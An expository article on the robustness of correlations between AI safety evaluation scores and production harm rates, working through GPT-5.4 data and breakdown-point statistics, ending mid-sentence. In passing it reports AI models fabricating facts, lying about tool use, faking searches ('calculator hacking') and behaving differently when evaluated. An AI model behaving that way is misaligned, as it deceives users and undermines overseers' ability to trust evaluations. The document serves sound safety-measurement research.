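# How many added evaluation results can reverse a correlation between proxy scores and measured harm

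## Proxy scores, measured harm and the correlation between them

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers and outside auditors run on a model, usually before its release, to judge how much harm it is likely to do once people use it. Testers mostly can't measure the harm itself before release, because it is rare and happens later, in private conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found extremist content in about 4.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. At that rate, a tester would have to read more than 200,000 responses, chosen at random from ordinary conversations, to expect ten examples.

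A proxy score is an evaluation result that evaluators use in place of a harm because it is easier to measure. The measured harm is the outcome that the proxy is meant to track, such as the rate of a misbehaviour in real use, and its measurement is also imperfect.

OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" score is a typical proxy. The prompts are conversations from real traffic, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and the score is the share of responses that break no content policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI still uses the scores in launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

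A score like this may be only loosely related to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and described a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which benchmark designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Usually nobody has checked that number against events outside the test, and halving a toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm.

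An evaluator can try to check a proxy by correlating its scores with measured harm. The evaluator collects n results, each pairing a proxy score with a measured harm for one model, harm category or configuration. This set of results is the panel. If high scores go with high harm across the panel, the evaluator has some reason to trust the proxy where no harm data exist yet. Correlations across models became a common tool for judging safety benchmarks after Ren, Basart and colleagues used them in *Safetywashing* (2024) to show that many such benchmarks closely track general capability.

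People draw different conclusions from high correlations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Misbehaviour rates in those responses had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in production, meaning real use by customers. Sheahan and Carroll took this as evidence that outside auditors can use public chats to estimate which failures are common and which are rare. They also ranked 11 models by how often a grading model found any misaligned behaviour in their WildChat responses. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.973 with one from Petri, an automated auditing tool developed at Anthropic. They were more cautious about this result, which is consistent with two explanations. WildChat may pick up a broad safety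 signal that extends to the serious failures Petri targets, or ordinary faults such as hallucination and over-compliance may largely drive both rankings.

A correlation between proxy scores and measured harm does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. If that gap were the same size for every model, the evaluation and production rates would correlate perfectly across models, but every estimate based on the evaluations would still be too low.

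### Three ways to compute a correlation

Write the proxy scores as x₁, …, xₙ and the measured harms as y₁, …, yₙ, with higher values worse on both axes. Pearson's correlation compares each value with the average of its own column:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A result adds to the numerator if it is above average on both axes or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on one and below average on the other. The denominator rescales the sum so that r lies between −1 and 1, and r equals −1 or 1 only when all the points lie on a sloping straight line.

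Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Replace the smallest x by 1, the next by 2 and so on, do the same for y, and give tied values the average of the ranks they share. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of result i.

Kendall's correlation works on pairs of results. A pair is concordant if the result with the higher proxy score also has the higher measured harm, and discordant if the order flips. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

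$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs in the panel. (This version is tau-a. A variant called tau-b shrinks the denominator when there are ties, which changes the size of the coefficient and never its sign.)

Four imaginary models have unsafe percentages of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some test, and misbehaviour rates of 1, 3, 2 and 10 per 100,000 responses in use. The averages are 2.5 and 4. The four products in Pearson's numerator are 4.5, 0.5, −1 and 9, which sum to 13. The squared deviations sum to 5 and 50, so r = 13/√250 ≈ 0.82. For Spearman, the harm ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4. Two models are out of place by one rank each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. For Kendall, five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

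If the worst model's rate were 100 instead of 10, Pearson's r would drop to 0.78. The other two coefficients would not change, because the order of the models would be the same.

### OpenAI's deployment-simulation data

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast, before a release, how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They take de-identified conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. Copies of GPT-5 Thinking, each with an instruction for one type of misbehaviour, then label the response. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that misbehaviour. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic from the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

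The study covers 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing facts or lying about using a tool. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the production outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

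Three forecast deployments with 20 categories each give 60 category–deployment pairs. Over these, forecast and realised rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 on the log scale. The log scale gives a tenfold difference the same weight between 2 and 20 as between 20 and 200, which suits these data because GPT-5.4's rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, but at least one error was much larger. For "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, the GPT-5.4 forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the realised rate was 35.2. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists the method among the company's current approaches.

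The 0.91 figure is for the simulated forecasts. Williams and colleagues also collected the older proxy, Challenging Prompts, as a baseline to beat. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, and the GPT-5.4 values are few enough to check by hand. The unsafe percentage is 100 minus the percentage of acceptable responses, so higher means worse. The production rate is the number of labelled responses per 100,000 assistant turns. Rank 1 is the lowest value.

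| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts (%) | Production rate per 100,000 | Rank, proxy | Rank, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0 | 63.4 | 9 | 8 |
| Violence | 16.9 | 13.7 | 8 | 5 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 110.2 | 7 | 9 |
| Hate | 5.7 | 39.0 | 6 | 7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4 | 12.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9 | 15.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3 | 1 |
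| Extremism | 0.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 3 |

For the nine results, the Pearson correlation is 0.40, the Spearman correlation is 0.78 and the Kendall correlation is 0.58. An evaluator could truthfully describe the results as weakly or strongly correlated, depending on which coefficient they reported.

Sexual content causes most of the gap between Pearson and Spearman. Its production rate is so far above the rest that it accounts for 63% of the squared deviations in that column, and so for much of Pearson's denominator. Its proxy score of 6.7 is close to the mean of 6.4, so it adds almost nothing to the numerator, and r is much lower as a result. Spearman is less affected because the category's ranks on the two measures differ by only two places. Taking logarithms of the production rates alone, which brings sexual content closer to the other categories,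 raises Pearson's correlation to 0.54. Violence also lowers the correlation, since it has the second-highest score on the test but a middling rate in production.

Of the 36 pairs, 28 are concordant, 7 are discordant and one is tied, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.58. This does not indicate weaker agreement than Spearman's 0.78, because the two coefficients use different scales and Kendall's is usually smaller when agreement is good. In the Petri comparison by Sheahan and Carroll, 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order, so Kendall's correlation is about 0.93, while Spearman's is 0.973.

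Sexual content may be so common in production, despite an unremarkable test score, because users raise it often. A production rate depends on how often users raise a subject and how often the model then fails, while Challenging Prompts measure only the failures, on cases picked for difficulty. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the subject's prevalence in real conversations. Their prevalence figures, taken from WildChat, are 5.9% for sexual content and 0.14% for hate, a ratio of about forty. This is only a plausible explanation, because WildChat is older than GPT-5.4's traffic and had different users.

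### What the categories can hide

Each result in this panel is a category, and all nine belong to one model, which limits what the correlation can support. Some misbehaviours are common in every recent GPT model and others are rare in all of them, so almost any measurement that picks up this stable pattern will correlate well with production rates. Over the same nine categories, the simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with its production rates. The production rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have a correlation of 0.97 with those of GPT-5.4, even though they involve no test of GPT-5.4.

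Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with this naive baseline, using a stricter measure of accuracy over all 20 categories, and found no overall advantage for the forecasts (p = 0.66). But among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight.

A release decision arguably depends on how a model differs from its predecessor, and Challenging Prompts predicted those differences poorly. Over three successive releases and nine categories, they correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, they were right in 7, about the same as chance, while the simulation was right in 12. One reason is that the proxy sometimes stayed at zero while the production rate changed. For extremism,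 the unsafe percentage on Challenging Prompts was 0.0 for all four models, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The Spearman correlation of 0.78 still holds for which misbehaviours are common in GPT-5.4, but it would be a stretch to cite it as evidence that a model with better scores is safer.

### A graded rate is not harm

The production column counts the responses that a grader has labelled as falling under a category such as self-harm. It is the best outcome measure in this literature that covers so many categories, but it doesn't record what users did after reading a response. It also gives every labelled response the same weight, whether the response was mildly careless or gave someone dangerous instructions. Most safety benchmarks don't measure severity either; Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they reviewed distinguish levels of it.

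Williams and colleagues also used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. They excluded business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Someone who misuses the models but takes basic precautions could easily fall outside the sample.

Proxy scores also depend on the grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effects of prompts and scoring methods by combining every prompt set from five popular benchmarks with every scorer, across 13 open models. Changing the scorer introduced more variation than changing the prompts. In the deployment-simulation study, the same graders label both the forecast and the outcome. This is the right design for testing a forecast because it keeps the measurement method constant. But a grader that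 over-reports harassment will do so in both, and this shared error can make the correlation with measured harm higher than the correlation with actual harm.

### The question

Readers may also use a correlation from the panel to predict results that nobody has collected yet, such as those for the next model, another category or a different configuration. A single coefficient gives little idea of how easily those results could reverse the correlation. Its direction matters most, because choosing the model with the lower proxy score tends to favour the less harmful model if the correlation is positive, even weakly, and the more harmful one if it is negative.

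In all three formulas, the denominator is positive whenever the coefficient is defined, so the coefficient has the same sign as the numerator. To reverse the correlation, added results must make the numerator negative.

Suppose a panel of n results has a positive correlation, and someone keeps all n and adds k more, chosen to lower the correlation as much as possible. Each added result must lie in an admissible region, the set of values it is allowed to take; an unsafe percentage, for instance, cannot exceed 100. The reversal count (not a standard statistical term) is the smallest k for which the correlation over all n + k results is negative. For the nine GPT-5.4 categories, n is 9, and there are three reversal counts to find, one for each coefficient.

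## How added results change Pearson's correlation

Write S for the numerator of Pearson's r:

$$S = \sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

The reversal count for r is the smallest number of added results that makes S negative. The sign of r depends only on S, so the denominator does not protect it from outliers. An extreme result inflates the denominator as well as the numerator, which could dampen its effect on the size of r. *The instability of the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2015) investigated this "dampening effect" and found that outliers can still distort r badly, especially when they are extreme on both axes.

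### The change in the numerator

An added result contributes a product to S. It also moves the two averages, which changes every other result's deviations. To account for both effects, we measure all values from the old averages and write the deviations of the k added results as (a₁, b₁), …, (aₖ, bₖ).

For any list of N pairs, the sum of products of deviations from the mean equals the plain sum of products minus the product of the two column totals divided by N. In the enlarged panel, the plain sum of products is S + Σaⱼbⱼ. The old deviations add up to zero, so the column totals are just Σaⱼ and Σbⱼ. The new numerator is therefore

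$$S' = S + \sum_j a_j b_j - \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)\left(\sum_j b_j\right)}{n+k}$$

This formula is exact for any panel and any added results. *Formulas for Robust, One-Pass Parallel Computation of Covariances and Arbitrary-Order Statistical Moments* (Pébay, 2008) proves an equivalent formula for merging two data sets, so that computers can process parts of a large data set separately and combine the answers.

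If all k results fall at the same place (a, b), the formula reduces to

$$S' = S + ab\,\frac{nk}{n+k}$$

The factor nk/(n+k) is slightly below 1 for a single added result. It grows with k but never reaches n. Each further copy has less effect than the one before, because the averages have already moved towards the copies' values.

### The nine GPT-5.4 categories

Nine categories have both a Challenging Prompts score and a production rate. Their averages are 6.43% and 30.47 per 100,000, and S is 852.3. A tenth category that never occurs in production would have a rate 30.47 below the average. Since the factor for one added result is 9/10, this category would lower S by 27.42 for every percentage point its proxy score is above the average. S would fall below zero if that score were more than 31.1 points above the average, which means a failure rate above about 37.5% on the evaluation prompts.

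That is far above the highest score in this panel, 21.0%. Across the four models that Williams and colleagues studied, the highest score in any of the nine categories was 29.4%, for harassment on GPT-5.1.

By the same arithmetic, adding a single category with no failures on the prompts would also reverse r if its production rate were above about 178 per 100,000. In GPT-5.4's traffic, four of the deception-related categories exceed that rate, and the most common, fabricated facts, occurs at 322.3 per 100,000. Challenging Prompts don't cover those categories, so their scores are unknown. If OpenAI extended the test to fabricated facts and the model failed fewer than about 3.2% of the new prompts, that one addition would make the correlation negative.

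The answer is different if the admissible region is limited to the observed ranges, 0.0% to 21.0% on the proxy and 3.7 to 110.2 in production:

| Added results (proxy %, production rate) | New S | New r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 852.3 | 0.40 |
| (21.0, 3.7) | 501.4 | 0.19 |
| (0.0, 110.2) | 390.6 | 0.14 |
| (21.0, 3.7) twice | 214.3 | 0.07 |
| (0.0, 110.2) twice | 12.9 | 0.004 |
| (0.0, 110.2) and (21.0, 3.7) | −89.7 | −0.03 |

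No single result within these ranges is enough to reverse the correlation, so the reversal count is two. One result would pass every prompt but be as common in production as sexual content. The other would fail as many prompts as harassment but be as rare in production as self-harm. All four values already appear in the panel, though not in these combinations, so anyone who checked one column at a time would find nothing unusual.

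The last two rows of the table show why the averages matter. A single result at (0.0, 110.2) lowers S more than one at (21.0, 3.7). But a second copy lowers S less than the first, because the first has already moved the averages toward it, and the two copies together narrowly fail to reverse the correlation. Adding one result at each of the two corners moves the averages much less, and the small remaining shift happens to lower S a little further.

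### Why the worst results sit at two corners

If the admissible region is a rectangle that covers the observed data, the worst k results can be found by checking only its corners, instead of searching over all possible values of 2k numbers. This is because S′ is linear in each added coordinate when everything else is fixed, so its minimum occurs with every coordinate at one end of its range. The slope with respect to the proxy score aⱼ is the harm of result j minus the *new* average harm. If result j has the highest admissible harm, this slope is positive, so the lowest proxy score minimizes S′. If it has the lowest admissible harm, the slope is negative and the highest proxy score minimizes S′.

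Every added result therefore belongs at the top-left corner (low score, high harm) or the bottom-right corner (high score, low harm). With k added results, only the number at each corner can vary, so there are k + 1 cases to try.

A simple rule follows when the region is symmetrical about the averages. From here on, measure a and b in standard deviations of the original panel, dividing by n rather than n − 1. In these units S equals nr. Put half of the added results at (a, −b) and half at (−a, b), with a and b positive. The deviations cancel on both axes, the averages stay where they were, and each added result lowers S by ab. So r turns negative when

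$$k > \frac{nr}{ab}$$

When k is odd, the added results can't be split evenly, so the left side becomes k − 1/(n + k), which rarely changes the answer.

The number of added results needed to reverse the correlation grows in proportion to the size of the panel and to the correlation, so a panel twice as large takes twice as many. The number falls as the product of the two distances grows, so a result that is extreme on one axis but close to average on the other does very little to reverse the correlation.

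For the 60 category–deployment pairs in the deployment-simulation study, where the forecast is the proxy score, r is 0.91 and nr is 54.6. Reversing the correlation takes 14 results at 2 standard deviations on both axes, or 7 at 3 standard deviations. A single result would have to be about 7.5 standard deviations from the mean on both axes, because the formula for one copy requires ab > (n + 1)r, or 55.5. These answers are the same for any r that rounds to 0.91.

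Reversing the correlation takes more added results if they are all in one corner than if they are split. The condition becomes k > nr/(ab − r), which gives 18 results instead of 14 at 2 standard deviations, and roughly 600 instead of 55 at 1 standard deviation. If ab is no larger than r, no number of copies is enough, because the averages move toward the copies and limit their effect on the correlation.

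Calculator hacking had a large forecasting error, but adding similar results would hardly help reverse the correlation. GPT-5.4's rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error in that deployment. On the log scale, the production rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is close to the average for the 20 categories, while the forecast is about 1.5 standard deviations below average. The product ab is only about 0.27. A thousand more categories like it would lower r substantially without making it negative. A correlation is a poor guide to the size of individual forecasting errors, and therefore so is the reversal count.

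### One result is enough if it can go anywhere

If an added result can have any proxy score and any measured harm, one is always enough to reverse Pearson's r. In *The Effect of a Single Point on Correlation and Slope*, Farnsworth (1990) showed that one added point can set r to any chosen value, and called this "a way to lie with statistics". One of Farnsworth's examples is an employer who hires one more person to hide a bias in the payroll data.

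An added point brings r to exactly zero if it lies on the curve ab = −(n + 1)r, where a and b now carry their signs. With 11 original points and r = 0.5, the product must be −6, so a point equally far out on both axes must be about 2.45 standard deviations from each average. The 37.5% threshold for the nine categories follows from the same condition. A production rate of zero is only 0.9 standard deviations below the average, so the proxy score must be 4.4 standard deviations above its own average.

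Farnsworth also considered whether standard diagnostics would flag the new point. These include leverage, which measures how far a point is from the average on the horizontal axis, and the studentised residual, which measures how far it is vertically from a line through the other points. In the 11-point example, any one added point that takes r to zero is flagged by at least one of these two diagnostics at the usual cut-offs. But a flag only means that a result is unusual, and deleting a genuine evaluation result because it disagrees with the others would be hard to defend.

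A small group of bad points can also reverse the sign of r in a large sample. Shevlyakov and Smirnov (2011), in *Robust Estimation of the Correlation Coefficient*, credit Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972) and Devlin, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1975) with observing that outliers can flip the sign. In the 2011 paper's simulation, most of the data came from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the rest came from one ten times as spread out with a correlation of −0.9. The average r was −0.33 in samples of 20 and −0.75 in samples of 1,000. With contamination this spread out, just under 1% of the data is enough to make the overall correlation negative, because each contaminating point has about a hundred times the weight of an ordinary one.

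### What a log scale changes

The 0.91 is a correlation between logarithms, so the standard deviations in the corner rule measure ratios. In the 20 GPT-5.4 pairs, one standard deviation is about a factor of 5 for the forecasts and 4.3 for the production rates. A result 2 standard deviations out at the bottom-right corner would have a forecast of about 450 per 100,000 and a production rate of about 1.4 per 100,000, an error of roughly 300-fold. It takes 14 errors of about that size or larger, with some forecasts too high and others too low, to reverse the correlation.

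If the other 40 pairs are about as spread out as GPT-5.4's, a single result at 7.5 standard deviations is impossible, because it would need a forecast of more than 100,000 incidents per 100,000 responses. The worst possible category would have a forecast of 100% and no incidents in the whole production sample. Reversing the correlation would take three such categories.

Much of this protection comes from the log scale. For the 20 GPT-5.4 pairs, the correlation is 0.88 with logarithms and 0.87 without, but the added result needed to reverse it is very different. A category that never occurs in production reverses the raw correlation if its forecast was above about 2.5% of responses, but reverses the log correlation only if the forecast was above about 26%. A category with a forecast of zero reverses the raw correlation if it occurs in more than about 2.9% of responses, but can't reverse the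 log correlation even if it occurs in every response.

Taking logarithms pulls in the high values, which dominate a raw correlation, but it also spreads out the low ones. A rate of zero has no logarithm, so an evaluator has to replace it with a positive number. When Williams and colleagues compare rates by their ratio, they add half an incident to the count and one response to the total. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, zero incidents becomes 0.07 per 100,000, which is about 4 standard deviations below the average on the log scale, compared with 0.7 on the raw scale. How much a zero can change the correlation therefore depends on the number of conversations sampled, since a sample ten times as large would make the replacement value ten times smaller.

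For the nine Challenging Prompts categories, this effect is strong enough that taking logarithms of the production rates makes the correlation more fragile, even though it raises r from 0.40 to 0.54. On the log scale, an added category with no incidents reverses r if its failure rate is above about 14%, compared with 37.5% on the raw scale. Two of the nine categories, harassment and violence, have scores above 14%. If added results stay within the observed ranges, taking logarithms makes the correlation less fragile. The two results that lower r the most only bring it to about zero, and a third is needed to make it negative.

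A reversal count depends on the scale used to compute r, and a higher correlation doesn't guarantee a higher count. An evaluator who uses a log scale should explain how they handle zeros.

### The influence function

Statisticians usually study this kind of sensitivity with the influence function, the rate at which a statistic changes when a tiny share of data is added at a given point. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially a first derivative. Devlin, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring derived it for Pearson's r in 1975. For data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on both axes, Croux and Dehon, in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, give it as

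$$\mathrm{IF}(a,b) = ab - \frac{r\,(a^2+b^2)}{2}$$

The first term is the new point's effect on the numerator. The second is its effect on the denominator, which grows whenever a point is far from average in any direction.

The formula follows from an exact one. Suppose k copies at (a, b) make up a share ε = k/(n + k) of the enlarged panel. Dividing the new numerator by n gives r + εab. Applying the same identity to each column paired with itself gives the new variances, so

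$$r' = \frac{r+\varepsilon ab}{\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon a^2)(1+\varepsilon b^2)}}$$

When ε is very small, this is close to r + ε·IF(a, b).

The influence function of r is unbounded. At the corner (d, −d) it equals −(1 + r)d², which falls without limit as d grows. Any share of the data, however small, can therefore seriously distort r if it is allowed to lie far enough away, although r itself can never go below −1. The breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make a statistic useless, expresses a related idea. When an admissible region limits a and b, those limits determine how large the influence can be.

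In simulations, Croux and Dehon drew samples of 100 points from a normal distribution with a true correlation of 0.8 and replaced some of them with points at (5, −5). With one point replaced, Pearson's r had a typical error of 0.37. With five, the typical error was about 1.0, so r had usually fallen to around −0.2. The exact formula gives almost the same results, with r at 0.44 for one replaced point and −0.20 for five.

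The influence function is less reliable for this purpose, because a reversal is rarely a small change. Here is one added result at (d, −d) in a panel with n = 60 and r = 0.91:

| Distance d, in standard deviations | r′ from the influence function | Exact r′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 5.4 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 7.5 | −0.85 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −2.22 | −0.28 |

The approximation is good for results that might plausibly occur. At 5.4 standard deviations it wrongly gives a correlation of zero, and at 10 it gives a value outside the range −1 to 1. This happens because growth in the denominator can push r through zero in the approximation, whereas in the exact formula it can only shrink r towards zero.

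The influence function is most clearly wrong for a result that is extreme on only one axis. With a = 15 and b = 0, it predicts that r drops from 0.91 to −0.77, but the true value is 0.42. r stays positive however large a becomes, because a result with exactly average harm adds nothing to the numerator.

Using the influence function for several results at once also makes the correlation look more fragile than it is. It implies that 9 results, split between the corners at 2 standard deviations on both axes, would reverse the correlation of 0.91. The exact count is 14, and r is still 0.19 after 9 results. An auditor can use the influence function to find which kinds of results change the correlation most, but needs S′ for the exact count.

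### The point that moves r most

Harary (2024), in *Efficient algorithms for the sensitivities of the Pearson correlation coefficient*, solved the closely related problem of finding which single point in a rectangular region changes r the most when added to a panel. The formula above with k = 1 gives the new correlation. Its highest and lowest values always occur either at a corner of the rectangle or where an edge crosses one of the two regression lines (the one predicting y from x or the one predicting x from y). At most eight points therefore need checking, however many results the panel contains. Harary compared the method with a search over a grid of 100 candidate points and got nearly identical answers for 98.28% of the synthetic data sets. He attributed the remaining differences to rounding and the coarse grid.

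When the correlation is positive, r rises as the added point moves along an edge toward the regression line, then falls once the point crosses it. The lowest r on each edge is therefore at one end, so the lowest r overall is at a corner, as in the calculation with S. The crossings matter only for making r higher.

But the added point that changes r most doesn't always reverse its sign. Harary measures the size of the change in either direction, and the largest change may be upwards. Suppose a panel of ten results has r = 0.2, and an added result can lie anywhere from half a standard deviation below the average to five above it on both axes. Panels of rates often have this lopsided shape because rates can't be negative. A point in the top-right corner changes r most, raising it to 0.76. A point in the bottom-right corner changes r much less, to −0.015, but reverses its sign.

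When r is at least 0.5, the ambiguity disappears because an upward change can't exceed 1 − r, which is at most r. Any change larger than r must therefore be downward and make the correlation negative. For weaker correlations, like the 0.40 for Challenging Prompts, an evaluator should check whether the lowest attainable r is negative instead of looking at the largest change. The lowest attainable r is negative exactly when the smallest attainable S′ is negative. The two minimums can occur at different corners, but if any admissible result reverses the correlation, the results at both of those corners do too.

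Harary's real-world example uses the daily closing prices of two investment funds in September 2008, one tracking the S&P 500 and the other the financial sector. Over one week, their correlation was 0.58. The largest change that one more day could cause was 1.156, which would take r to −0.58. That figure depends heavily on the admissible region, which allowed either fund to fall to zero. The largest change occurs when one fund is worthless and the other is at its highest price of the week. The next day, both funds fell sharply, and the p-value dropped from 0.305 to 0.005, which for six points implies a correlation of about 0.94. The calculation correctly described how much r could change, but it didn't estimate how likely any change was.

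The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero by chance if the two quantities are unrelated. It reaches its maximum of 1 when r is exactly 0. Harary proves that if a result in the region can bring r to zero or past it, some point in the region gives a p-value of 1. Adding a result at that point is the worst case for the p-value, and it leaves no evidence for a correlation in either direction. A result further into the corner makes r negative and lowers the p-value again, and in a small panel the reversed correlation could be statistically significant.

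Harary leaves the problem of several added points open, but reports, without a published proof, that each of them must also lie at a corner or a crossing. For the sign of r, the argument from S′ solves the problem for any k, because only two corners are ever needed. Repeating the worst single result can overestimate how many results are needed to reverse the correlation. For the nine GPT-5.4 categories, within the observed ranges, a reversal takes three copies of (0.0, 110.2), but only two results if one is placed at each of the two corners.

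## Breakdown points, bounded scores and rank correlations

One added result can always reverse Pearson's r if it can take any value. Evaluation scores usually have limits, though, and an evaluator can also use Spearman's or Kendall's correlation, which a single extreme result can't change much in a large panel. The limits and the choice of correlation both affect how many added results are needed for a reversal, but not always in the expected direction. In the GPT-5.4 data, two added categories can turn Spearman's correlation negative while r stays positive.

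### Adding results or replacing them

The reversal count is closely related to the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make a statistic useless. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls introducing the idea in a 1968 thesis and refining it in a 1971 paper. Hampel wanted the breakdown point to indicate how far the influence function's approximation would hold.

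Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. An adversary replaces k of the n observations with any values at all, and the breakdown point is the smallest share k/n that lets the adversary push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, write this as

$$\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k : \sup_{x'} D\big(T(x),T(x')\big)=\infty\Big\}$$

where T is the statistic, x is the original sample, x′ is any sample that differs from x in at most k observations, and D is a distance between two values of the statistic. An average has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one huge number is enough to ruin it. A median has a breakdown point of about one half.

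In another version, the adversary keeps all n observations and adds k more, so the bad share is k/(n + k). Reversing a correlation takes fewer replacements than additions, because each replacement can also remove a result that supports the correlation. Suppose 60 results are in the same order on both axes. By the formulas derived below, making Kendall's correlation negative takes 25 added results or 18 replaced ones, and making Spearman's negative takes 16 added or 13 replaced.

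The reversal count uses added results because it concerns results that nobody has collected yet. Replacing results is more appropriate when the concern is that some existing results are wrong.

### Breakdown for a statistic that cannot reach infinity

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so no adversary can push it arbitrarily far, and the usual definition of breakdown never applies. Hampel had correlations in mind from the start, but concedes that breakdown points for them never became popular. One reason may be that nobody agreed on what should count as breakdown for a correlation.

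Yves-Laurent Grize proposed two definitions of breakdown for a rank correlation in an unpublished 1978 thesis. Davies and Gather (2005) discuss both in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. Under the first, a rank correlation breaks down when there is enough contamination for an adversary to move it to 1 or −1, whichever they choose. Under the second, it breaks down when there is enough to move its absolute value to either 0 or 1. The breakdown point of Spearman's correlation approaches 100% in large samples of unrelated variables under the first definition, but Grize found a distribution for which it is 10% under the second.

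Capéraà and Garralda suggested a simpler test in 1997, which starts with a perfect correlation and finds the smallest share of contamination that brings it to zero or below. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw adopt this definition in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2019).

Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, comes closest to the reversal count. Werner studies formulas that rank items by a score, with one coefficient for each feature. Breakdown occurs when bad data can flip the sign of every non-zero coefficient, which may invert the predicted ranking. An infinite coefficient is a poor criterion for breakdown here because it essentially amounts to random guessing, which is better than an inverted ranking.

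The reversal count uses Werner's criterion, a change of sign, but applies it to a single correlation and counts added results instead of replaced ones. It also starts from the panel's actual correlation and limits the additions to an admissible region.

Starting from the actual panel matters because a breakdown point can depend heavily on the sample. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives an example with 11 numbers, five of which are equal. Replacing one number can reduce the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread known for its robustness, to zero. If all 11 numbers were different, this would take five replacements.

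Davies and Gather don't think "breakdown" is the right word for correlations. In their rejoinder, they take 20 points with a Spearman correlation of −0.332 and move them one at a time. The correlation is 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen. Under Grize's first definition, the last sample counts as a breakdown, yet each value correctly describes the points it was computed from. By contrast, if someone moves 20 numbers far to the right one by one, their median stays near its old value for nine moves and then jumps at the tenth.

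This objection to the word is fair, and it applies to reversals too. A fall from 0.02 to −0.02 is not a collapse, and the negative value would be correct for the enlarged panel. But the change of sign still matters if someone uses it to choose between models. Xuming He (2005) similarly notes in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that zero is often special for a statistical test even where it has no special role for an estimate, so the right definition depends on what the statistic is for.

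### Limits on the scores protect Pearson's r

Pearson's r has a breakdown point of zero on unbounded data, because a single result can always reverse the correlation if it is distant enough. But a failure rate must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how many standard deviations it can be from the average.

For example, a panel of 20 results might have proxy scores and measured harm that both lie between 0 and 1, with averages of 0.5, standard deviations of 0.25 (dividing by n) and a correlation r of 0.8. Added results lower r most at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are each 2 standard deviations from the average on both axes. In these units the numerator of r is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and each added result subtracts 4 when the additions are split evenly between the two corners. Four results therefore bring r to exactly zero. A fifth makes it −0.10, so the reversal count is five. A panel of 200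 results with the same averages, spread and correlation would need 41.

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw reach the same answer from another direction. They make correlations robust by first passing each column through a function that can't exceed some limit, and then computing Pearson's r on the transformed values. If a share ε of the data is contamination, the lowest correlation an adversary can achieve is

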